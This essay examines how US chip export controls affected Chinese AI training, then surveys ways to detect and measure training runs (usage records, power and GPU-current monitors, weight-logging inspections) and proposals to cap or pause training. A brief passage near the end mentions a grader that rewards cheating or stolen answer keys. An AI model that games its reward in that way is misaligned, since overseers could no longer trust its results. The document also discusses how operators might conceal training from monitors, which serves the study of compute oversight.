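DeepSeek (2024) trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay under the first export limits. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and its pre-training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

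C ≈ 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or a third of the figure in the EU's AI Act. The company's engineers, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the cost at about 250 billion operations per token, which makes 3.7 × 10²⁴ in all. The formula leaves out the work of relating tokens to each other, which probably explains most of the difference.

Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on the whole cluster. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, of which post-training took only 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost was $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

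The clearest effect of the controls is on the number of chips. DeepSeek's network design could in theory connect 16,384 of them, but Zhao and colleagues write that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" the company installed just over two thousand. A full network running for the same 54 days could have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Nobody knows whether DeepSeek would have paid for eight times as many chips, but according to ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, its chief executive has repeatedly said the company is short of compute.

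Chip controls have had a fairly narrow effect on training methods, but in a documented case an export rule changed how a developer trained a model. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which exchange data with other chips in the same server at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. It therefore avoided tensor parallelism during training, a technique that splits the arithmetic of each layer among several chips and requires them to exchange results constantly.

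Zhao and colleagues also present other choices as responses to the H800, but these would have made sense on an unrestricted chip too. V3 sends each token to eight specialised parts of the network, on at most four servers. The token crosses the slow network between servers once for each server, then travels over the faster links inside it. Those inner links are about four times as fast as the outer ones on an H800 and would have been about nine times as fast on an H100, so the arrangement would have been at least as useful there. The DualPipe scheduling method keeps chips calculating while data travels between servers, but the export rule had not slowed the links between servers.

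DeepSeek also did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as using 16-bit numbers. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's. Any company that pays for chips would want this saving, so DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic is weak evidence that it was responding to export controls.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as leading closed models such as GPT-4o. That result is weak evidence of what the stricter 2023 rule did, because DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the first rule had allowed Nvidia to sell.

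### Traces of Blackwell chips

Newer Chinese models appear to have used better hardware. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, reported signs that six models released by four Chinese companies since April had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The six include DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Blackwell is the generation that followed the H100, and the United States does not allow its export to China.

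The method uses the random numbers that fill a model's weights before training starts. These numbers depend on a starting value and on how many processor cores the chip has, and some of them barely change during training. The researchers searched for combinations of starting value and chip that would reproduce those numbers. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that the method was correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that in one test, a B300 chip reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not.

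The match is good evidence of which chip created the initial weights. A developer could then have moved the model to other hardware to train it, and the researchers say only that the match "supports, without proving" the inference that Blackwell chips did the training. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* also quotes their warning that the traces don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he has not named them, and no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

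The report estimates that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, and that some of the clusters cost $200 million to $300 million. At the assumed $70,000 a chip, that would buy about 2,900 to 4,300 chips. If 3,000 B200s ran for 75 days at 40% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, they would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly five times V3's total. The researchers are not confident in their chip counts, but if this rough estimate is close, the largest Chinese runs grew severalfold while the controls on chip sales were in force. By Ashby's test, the controls did not hold the size of runs steady, though they may have kept it lower than it would otherwise have been.

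### Renting and smuggling

A Chinese company could have obtained Blackwell chips by renting them abroad or by smuggling them. Renting was done openly, and most people read the law as permitting it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described more than $21 billion of investment in AI data centres across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and expected much of the capacity to serve Chinese customers who had reserved it for five to seven years. Cheap land and power may have attracted some of this investment, but Chinese demand also mattered. One Singapore-based operator told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

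The evidence on smuggling is weaker. In December 2025, six unnamed people told The Information that DeepSeek was training its next major model on thousands of diverted Blackwell chips. They said dealers had taken servers apart in Southeast Asian data centres, passed them through customs under false descriptions and reassembled them in China. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of this. The Blackwell traces in DeepSeek's later models are as consistent with legally rented chips as with smuggled ones.

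The US Commerce and Justice departments have also confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. An investigation does not establish guilt, and the purchases alone do not show how many of the chips reached Chinese developers.

In July 2026, days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, alleged that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, a Blackwell product, and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Tribune's *Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3*.

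Kratsios published no evidence with the statement. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two launched so close together. Moonshot has denied that the gains came from distillation and credited changes to its architecture. The White House statement in July said only that Moonshot had "likely" used the servers in Thailand to train K3, but in November the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk told Hindustan Times that it had done so, and attributed this to the White House. The Blackwell traces support the claim that Moonshot had access to such chips, but not that the chips were in Thailand.

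### Licences, prices and Chinese chips

Some advanced chips could also enter China legally. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the figures in November, and Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The total is close to the 890,000 that the think tank IAPS, in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, had expected the January 2026 rule to allow. IAPS thought exports on this scale would seriously boost Chinese frontier AI.

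Few of the chips seem to have arrived. About ten companies had permission to buy H200s by May, but none had received any, and in July a Commerce official said very few had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China, according to its statement in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. The licences therefore had little effect on the models that Chinese companies trained in 2026.

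Prices are a better measure of how scarce the best chips have become. A rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in the autumn of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Chinese companies had also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards that year to make up for the shortage. The premium on a smuggled rack partly pays for legal risk, so it overstates the cost of computing for a company that can rent. Scarcity has also varied over time. In September 2024, renting Nvidia chips was cheaper in China than in the United States, and many Chinese computing centres stood idle because inexperienced owners had put chips in small or badly located facilities.

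Chinese-made chips have not yet filled the gap. Tom's Hardware puts the 2026 supply of domestic AI chips at up to 3.5 million, including about a million made overseas, against demand well above 5 million. These counts don't adjust for speed, and most of the domestic chips are slower than Nvidia's. Leading Chinese laboratories still depend on Nvidia for their flagship models, especially for pre-training, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

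There are exceptions. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on its own AI chips. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* gives 2027 as the target date. V5 has not been released, but DeepSeek is one of the companies best known for getting high performance from Nvidia hardware, so a move to Huawei would be a large change in the chips used for training.

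### How many months a rule might cost

The limit on rented computing that took effect in November 2026 threatens the route that mattered most. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published a model of the limit's likely effect. It estimates that rented computing makes up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The second share is higher because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, which implies a total of about 3.6 million suitable for training such models.

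ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and they have already changed considerably. In April, it put rented computing at more than a third of China's total. The Institute for Progress expects that share to be a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

The model expresses the rule's effect as a delay. If Chinese companies reach some level of compute in June that they would otherwise have reached in March, the delay is three months. A simple formula shows how a loss of chips turns into a loss of time. If a rule removes a fraction *f* of the compute at once, and the total otherwise grows by a factor of *g* a year, then

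delay in years = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln *g*.

A company makes up a given loss of compute sooner when its compute is growing faster. Losing a third of its compute sets it back seven months if its total doubles each year, and between four and five months if it triples.

The main uncertainty in ChinaTalk's model is how much of the rented computing the rule will stop, which accounts for about half the spread in the results. Each additional tenth of that computing the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028.

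That share depends on how much computing the rule covers, how much of that BIS licenses anyway, and how much of the rest continues illegally. As an invented example, suppose the rule covers 90% of rented computing, BIS licenses a fifth of that, and a quarter of the rest continues illegally. The rule then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 54%, of rented computing, which at ChinaTalk's rate means a delay of about six months. If half of the unlicensed computing continues illegally instead, the share falls to 36% and the delay to about four months.

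The exemption for recommender systems could matter as much as leakage. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this company to be ByteDance. If BIS accepted that most of this computing ranks videos, a large part of the rented supply would be exempt from the limit. ChinaTalk welcomes the rule but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it.

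The model counts installed chips, but a delay in compute does not necessarily delay training. A company that loses a third of its chips could keep its next flagship AI model on schedule by serving fewer customers. Something like this may have happened in 2025. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that chip shortages had hurt Chinese companies most after training, when users faced slow responses, usage limits and dropped connections. Moonshot admitted that Kimi K2 was very slow.

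### The gap between American and Chinese models

Government assessments have put several Chinese models roughly six to eight months behind American ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, and in July it found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older, according to the National Law Review. Chris McGuire, a former US official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that a joint assessment by the US and British governments put Kimi K3 closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities.

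| Chinese model | Compared with | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | American frontier | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | American models, cyber capabilities only | Closer to 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates agree surprisingly well, given that they cover different models and skills, but they are too few and too different in method to show whether the gap is growing. Tom's Hardware suggests that it could reach nine months because of the new export rules and American companies' efforts to prevent distillation. In late November, Anthropic's best public model scored 65 on a widely used index and the best Chinese model scored 47. But changes to the index's methods in the preceding weeks had taken some points off Chinese models' scores.

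The gap is also smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. If two developers used equally good methods and efficiency improved threefold a year, a seven-month lag would mean the follower had about half the leader's training compute, or about a third if efficiency improved sixfold. The largest training runs exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, which is at least six times the rough estimate above for a Blackwell-trained Chinese model. Distillation or better methods may explain the difference, or the estimate may be too low.

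### Slower training or better methods

People who think the controls slowed Chinese training can point to DeepSeek's unfilled network, the price of smuggled racks and the trouble companies took to rent chips abroad, all of which are hard to explain if the controls haven't burdened Chinese developers. People who think the controls backfired point to efficient models such as V3 and to Huawei's growing role. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes China's adaptations to the controls as "increasingly durable".

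The evidence that chip controls slowed Chinese developers, at least by limiting the size of their clusters, is much stronger than the evidence that scarcity produced better methods. DeepSeek itself cited a chip shortage, and it had little reason to invent one that its rivals could exploit. Most of V3's techniques save money on any hardware, so developers had reason to use them even without a shortage. Scarcity probably did make Chinese engineers work harder on efficiency, but American companies also want to spend less, and they can copy whatever Chinese developers publish. The Chinese government promotes domestic chips for its own reasons, and Huawei might have improved its products without the American controls.

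Neither side can measure the effect, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI training would have gone without export controls. Suppose China is now seven months behind the United States. That gap could mean the controls slowed China by four months, if it would otherwise have been three months behind, or that the pressure they created helped it catch up, if it would otherwise have been nine months behind. Comparing the two countries does not solve the problem, because they also differ in investment, in the number of large developers and in when their companies started.

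A second difficulty is that the controls leaked. The Chinese developers with the best recent models seem to have had access to Blackwell chips anyway, so their success may show only that the limits did not reach them. If they had done well with only the chips they were allowed to buy, that would suggest that access limits matter little. A small effect from leaky controls doesn't tell us how large an effect well-enforced controls would have.

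The limit on rented computing is a better test because it should hurt some developers more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers use a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware. If the limit works, Moonshot's and Alibaba's training runs should become smaller or later than other developers'. A person familiar with Moonshot said that losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

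American companies have been making distillation harder at about the same time, which makes the effects of the two measures harder to separate. They may still differ, however. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on distillation to slow intermediate releases, which depend on post-training, and limits on compute to slow the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. If a Chinese company kept updating its existing models but stopped producing newly pre-trained ones, that would therefore suggest a shortage of compute.

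The first reported delay probably began for some reason other than the new rule, even if the rule prolongs it. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but Reuters reported on 26 November that it was behind schedule. One source said the rule could push the release into 2027. But the rule had been in force for only a week, and data centres already serving Chinese customers have until February to obtain licences. A model due in November should have finished most of its training before the rule existed.

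Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If DeepSeek V5 matches the best American models after training mainly on Huawei chips, a limit on Nvidia chips will constrain Chinese training much less than before, whether or not the controls made Huawei's chips good enough.

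## Detecting and measuring training runs from outside

Outsiders learn the size of Chinese training runs mostly from the developers' own reports and from traces in the weights they release. Western regulators also rely on what developers tell them, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check it. A government that wanted to limit the size of training runs would first have to find out whether a run was under way, how large it was and which model it was producing.

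### What an outsider could observe

| Source of information | Whether training is under way | How large the run is | Which run it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage records | Suggestive | Fair estimate, within one provider | Customer only |
| Workload classification | Usually | No | No |
| Network traffic | Suggestive | Poor estimate | No |
| Power draw | Usually, with a fast enough meter | Weak limits | No |
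| Logged weights and a training record | Yes, if the record is genuine | Yes, if the record is genuine | Yes, if the record is genuine |

Cloud companies already record, for billing, how many chips each customer used, of what type, for how long and with what network connections. If a customer used 7 million H100-hours, the chips would have performed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed, or between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ at a more realistic utilisation of 30% to 50%. The provider can tell that the customer is close to the EU's threshold, but not on which side. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. However, the records cover only one provider, and a developer that owns its chips doesn't appear in them.

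Chip-hours also don't distinguish training from other work. Software can try to tell them apart using measurements such as processor use, memory traffic and power. Ansari cites a classifier that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but under cooperative conditions. The classifier depends on counters inside machines that the operator controls.

Network traffic is another clue, because chips that train a model together exchange results at every step and need much faster connections than chips that run a finished model. But the amount of traffic depends on how engineers divide the work, so an observer who estimated the size of a run from its traffic could be badly wrong. DeepSeek, for instance, arranged V3's training to suit slower links between chips.

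An outsider can measure electricity use by clamping a meter around a supply cable, without relying on the operator's hardware. Training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A climate simulation could use just as much, so the amount alone does not identify training. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm. Studies from that autumn have begun to examine this.

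All these methods apply only to chips whose location the monitor already knows. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. Epoch AI used sources such as sales records and company documents to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but a monitor would still have to find out where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to be the first part of verification to fail as better training methods reduce the number of chips a violation requires.

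### Training in simulated data-centre power

In each step of a large training run, the chips calculate at high power and then draw less while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second. Chips that serve users handle a changing mix of requests, so their power use fluctuates without a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter at the edge of a data centre could detect the rhythm of training.

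Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated the power draw. Their model of training came from an earlier study of grid stability, which drew on published measurements. It has between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second. Calculation fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% while the chips exchange data. They made the cycle length drift because overheating chips and congested networks change the length of a step in real runs. They built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real measurements.

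Each simulated data centre had one main job, either training or inference, which accounted for 90% of peak AI power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs ran in the background. The researchers scaled the total power to that of a single accelerator, with a peak of 850 watts, reasoning that detection depends on the proportions between workloads and hardly at all on absolute power.

The detector divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures the strength of the fluctuation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that gives the highest score:

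V = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency steps moved) / 36.

The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the strength at the chosen frequency to the median strength in that frame. A steady rhythm 2.7 times as strong as the median in every frame would score 1, and the threshold was about 0.91. A drifting rhythm loses some points each time its frequency changes but can still score well, whereas random fluctuations rarely stay strong along any smooth path.

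Kimpson and colleagues set their detector's threshold so that 1% of simulated recordings without a main training run exceeded it. They tested 200 recordings of each kind at six levels of drift. The detector found every undisguised run at drift levels up to moderate and 96% at the highest level. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of the steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

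These results require a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second lowered it almost as much, because this smooths out a cycle that lasts about a second. An ordinary billing meter, which adds up energy over many minutes, would not work, but a suitable meter can be simple.

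The detector responds to any rhythm of the right kind, so a scientific program that repeats a cycle could trigger it, as could running a finished model over a large batch of documents. A chip's own power management can also produce a rhythm in the same range. The 1% false-alarm rate will hold only if ordinary work in real data centres looks like the simulated inference, and nobody has tested this at a real facility.

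### Real current from one GPU

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, worked with real hardware, but on a very small scale. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from a single Nvidia H200, using a coil clamped around one of its power cables. The AI jobs all used a 168-million-parameter model, about 1/4,000 the size of DeepSeek-V3.

Earlier work had used labelled examples to teach software to recognise training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, published 930 ordinary five-second recordings from an H200, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Kimpson reports that their classifier was 97% accurate on model families absent from its training data. But when he tested his own recordings with a version they had trained on more examples, it labelled every window of prompt processing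 as training.

Kimpson's main method needs no examples of training. The operator declares what the chip will do, the verifier records that work, and software flags anything that looks different. The declared work here was generating text, processing prompts and sitting idle. Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and summarised each one with 25 measurements. A program called an isolation forest then rated how unusual each window was, based on how easily random divisions of the data separated it from the rest. He used separate recordings of declared work to set the threshold for flagging a window.

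The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training. It also flagged 0.6% of the windows of declared text generation on the test day, and each of these was the first window of a recording. To test the method as a continuous monitor, Kimpson had it raise an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows were suspicious. The monitor caught all 188 complete training episodes he had placed among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

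The last figure is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of those 8.8 hours. With no false alarms in 0.475 hours of text generation, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/0.475, or 6.3 an hour. The test is therefore consistent with anything from none to 63,000 false alarms an hour in a data centre with 10,000 such monitors. Kimpson also measured the 99.9% detection rate on the data he had used to develop the method. Only the false-alarm and continuous-monitoring results come from a day he had set aside for testing.

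The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the recording, the monitor flagged all prompt processing. A recording made on one day gave many false flags on other days. If the recording includes training, the monitor can miss later training, so he recommends that the verifier witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training.

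Attempts to conceal training made it harder to detect in some of the simulated data centres, usually at considerable cost to the operator. They made little difference on the single GPU, but Kimpson did not tailor them to the detector there. Neither study measured a real training run spread over many chips, which is the case that matters most for compute rules.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

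A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so with a 1% false-alarm rate per window, a data centre that never trains anything would set off about three false alarms a day, or a little over a thousand a year.

Suppose an agency monitors 100 data centres for 30 days, and one of them secretly trains a model for a single day.

| | Windows | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited training | 288 | 96% | 276 |
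| Permitted work | 863,712 | 1% | 8,637 |
| Total | 864,000 | | 8,913 |

Only about one alarm in 32 is genuine, even though the detector finds nearly all the training. Inspectors who investigated every alarm separately would spend almost all their time on permitted work.

The agency can do much better by looking at how alarms cluster. On the day of the secret run, one data centre has 276 alarms when it would normally have three. Kimpson and colleagues turned this idea into a formal test. For each window they calculated *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated inference windows with a score at least as high, and then multiplied a running total by 1/(2√*p*). A typical window with *p* = 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.71, and one with *p* = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 simulated ones multiplies it by 35. The total starts at 1 and the test raises an alarm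 at 1,000, so two such windows in a row at the start of monitoring are enough to trigger it.

Without prohibited training, the multipliers average 1, and the chance that the total ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the test raised three false alarms. At that rate, the agency in the example would get four or five false alarms in the month instead of 8,637. But the calculation assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent, and a customer who ran the same rhythmic batch job every night could trigger the test repeatedly.

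### From electricity to operations

Detecting training is easier than measuring it. The same three researchers, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how well electricity use limits the number of operations. In simplified form,

E = *r*C + E₀,

where E is the total energy, C the number of operations, *r* the energy per operation and E₀ the energy for everything else, such as cooling. A meter measures only E. If *r* were constant, an inspector could work out C fairly well, but it depends on the length of the numbers, the values the chip is multiplying and its voltage.

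The energy an Nvidia A100 used per operation, *r*, ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule. Even when the chip used only 16-bit numbers, *r* ranged from 1.10 to 2.19. If the chips in a data centre used 5 million kilowatt-hours (1.8 × 10¹³ joules) during a 16-bit training run, they could have performed between 8.2 × 10²⁴ and 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a range that again includes the EU's threshold.

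Kimpson and colleagues also calculated how much undeclared computation a power meter could miss when the inspector knows the declared number format. In the worst case, it is between 0.41 and 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in that format. The inspector could lower the upper figure to 0.34 by rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware and measuring its energy use, and to 0.059 with further assumptions about the chip and the hidden work. But both reductions require the inspector to know the chip's clock speed, and no method of establishing it without trusting the operator is ready for use. The measurements came from one GPU model and relied on the chip's own energy counter, so an outside meter would probably do somewhat worse.

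A power meter is better suited to detecting an undeclared run than to enforcing a precise limit on the number of operations. Usage records give a better estimate of a run's size if a reliable party keeps them. An inspector needs evidence from the model itself to establish which run the chips carried out.

### Checking a claimed run against its weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) makes the best-known proposal of this kind. It relies on the fact that the weights at any point in training are the nearly unique result of the data, settings and starting numbers the developer used.

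1. At random moments, firmware on each chip copies the part of the model in its memory to the owner's storage. It also saves a hash, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing its contents.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints of the whole model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the transcript behind each one.
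4. On trusted machines, the inspectors and the developer repeat short segments of the run from one checkpoint to the next. The results should match closely, though small hardware errors prevent a perfect match.

Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 3,800 of them for 30 days, enough for 10²⁵ FLOP at the full speed Shavit assumed. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, 95% of those 3,800 will have at least one. A randomly chosen chip then has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence of the run. Inspecting *n* chips finds at least one with evidence with probability 1 − 0.964ⁿ, which passes 90% at 63 chips. At 63 chips every 30 days, the company would have to submit to about 770 inspections a year.

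When the rule limits total compute, a copy of the model saved before the run reaches the limit does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach twice the limit, and a regulator who wants to catch smaller violations has to inspect as though the limit were lower.

Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved problems. Researchers had already found ways to forge records in earlier schemes for proving who had trained a model, and no method was provably secure. Many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features. There was also no simple way for firmware to distinguish training a model from running a climate simulation.

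To guard against forgery, developers would commit to their training data before a run began. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend this safeguard to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its data during training. This limitation matters more now that developers spend much more of their compute on reinforcement learning. Three years after Shavit's proposal, Ansari still ranked cryptographic proof of training among the least mature verification methods.

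### What the measurements leave out

Power readings would be the same for the two laboratories in the earlier example, one with a careful grader and one whose grader rewards cheating, because the electricity needed to change a weight does not depend on whether the change makes the model more honest. Usage records and network traffic would not distinguish them either.

In a more extreme case, the program in some of Kimpson's training runs calculated every update and then discarded it, so the model learned nothing. His software flagged every window of one such run, just as it did for ordinary training. The current shows that the chip is doing the arithmetic of training, which is nearly the same whether or not the program keeps the updates.

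Logged weights are more closely related to a model's behaviour, but a hash of them contains no usable information about it, and even the full weights are billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. The transcript is more useful because it includes the data and the training objective. Inspectors could use it to discover that a grader rewarded stolen answer keys, if they knew to look. They could also test the finished model. Shavit envisaged rules that rely on such checks, such as a limit on how well a model may perform on certain tests if it has had a large amount of reinforcement learning in writing code. Such a rule would cover training content, which a limit on operations does not, but it would require much deeper access to the developer's work.

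### Trade secrets and private data

Developers have good reason to resist that access. A transcript contains almost everything a competitor would want, including the data, the methods and copies of the model. Cloud customers may also object to their provider examining their work for a government. Physical measurements can reveal secrets too. Kimpson and colleagues cite research that recovered details of a model's architecture from a GPU's magnetic field, though a slow meter at the edge of a building probably reveals much less than a fast probe beside a chip.

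Shavit's main safeguard is a neutral cluster that both sides trust and that is disconnected from outside networks. The developer first gives inspectors only hashes of its transcript. It later loads the real files into the cluster, where a program checks that they match the hashes, repeats parts of the run and tests whether the run followed the rules. The inspectors learn whether the run passed but never see the files. A developer that does not want inspectors in its building could remove any storage from the selected chips and send them to a neutral site.

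If inspectors verified a training transcript by rerunning the training on a separate cluster, the developer's secrets would be only as safe as that cluster. Rival governments would have to agree on who builds the cluster's chips and writes its software, and its hardware would have to resemble the developer's closely enough to reproduce the training. Developers would also have to store their transcripts securely until an inspection, including checkpoints that can each take up terabytes.

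Shavit leaves personal computers out of the scheme because policing how people use their own machines would be unacceptable. The exclusion protects privacy, but it has the known drawback that small training runs and copies of finished models can escape the system.

### Training spread over several sites

A large run can be split across several buildings and companies. If ten firms each contributed a tenth of the chips, each firm's records would show a run a tenth of the size. The power meter at each site might show that training was happening, but not that all ten sites were training the same model. Ansari notes that workload classification also becomes less accurate when training is distributed across providers.

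In the sampling example, suppose the 3,800 chips were spread across ten companies that each own 100,000 chips. An inspector who visited only one company would need to check 633 of its chips in a month to have a 90% chance of finding evidence. A single authority inspecting all ten would still need to check only about 633 chips in total, or 63 at each company. Shavit therefore suggests treating all owners as a single owner of the world's chips. Logged weights could help connect the sites, since each part of the model should trace back to the same transcript.

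Such a system would need a large international body. Shavit assumed a world with 10 million chips and estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could find runs of 10²⁵ FLOP with 90% probability. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. For the 20.2 million frontier AI chips Epoch AI has since counted, the same calculation gives nearly 470 inspectors, if the average chip is as fast as Shavit assumed. Every major chip-owning country would also have to admit the inspectors, which would be much harder to achieve than hiring them.

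### Measurement without correction

Monitoring can observe several variables of training but does not control them. Usage records show the chip-hours used, a power meter detects the pattern of power use during a run, and a genuine training transcript records nearly all of the developer's choices.

Meters and usage records work during a run, when there is still time to stop it. Shavit's inspections could also take place during a run, but in his main example inspectors find the evidence up to 30 days after the run ends, by which time the developer may already have copied the finished model.

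With an outside meter, the measurement depends less on the developer's honesty, but somebody still has to declare the permitted work and let inspectors install the equipment. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of guilt, as in a financial audit. This gives developers a reason to comply only if somebody can act on the evidence.

Monitoring can detect a training run but cannot stop it. In Ashby's terms, it is a thermostat's sensor without the heater. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may turn out to have an innocent explanation. An alarm could also expose a developer that had failed to report a run as the law requires. The likelihood of an alarm may deter some developers, but a run continues until the developer or someone else with the power to stop it does so. Detecting training within three seconds is therefore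 of limited use if an agency needs months to obtain an order.

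## Caps on training, limits built into chips, and pauses

An alarm about a training run is useful only if somebody can stop the run. A law could forbid runs above a certain size, a chip could stop calculating when it reaches a limit, or a developer could halt its own training. Such laws and chips are still proposals, but OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own training in 2026.

### How much compute the proposals would allow

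Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify amounts of compute. The proposed treaty on superintelligence has the lowest cap and would also prohibit research into more efficient training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of rules and devices for halting training runs above a limit. Two other plans from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, would allow much larger runs but also limit processing speed. The last column of the table assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

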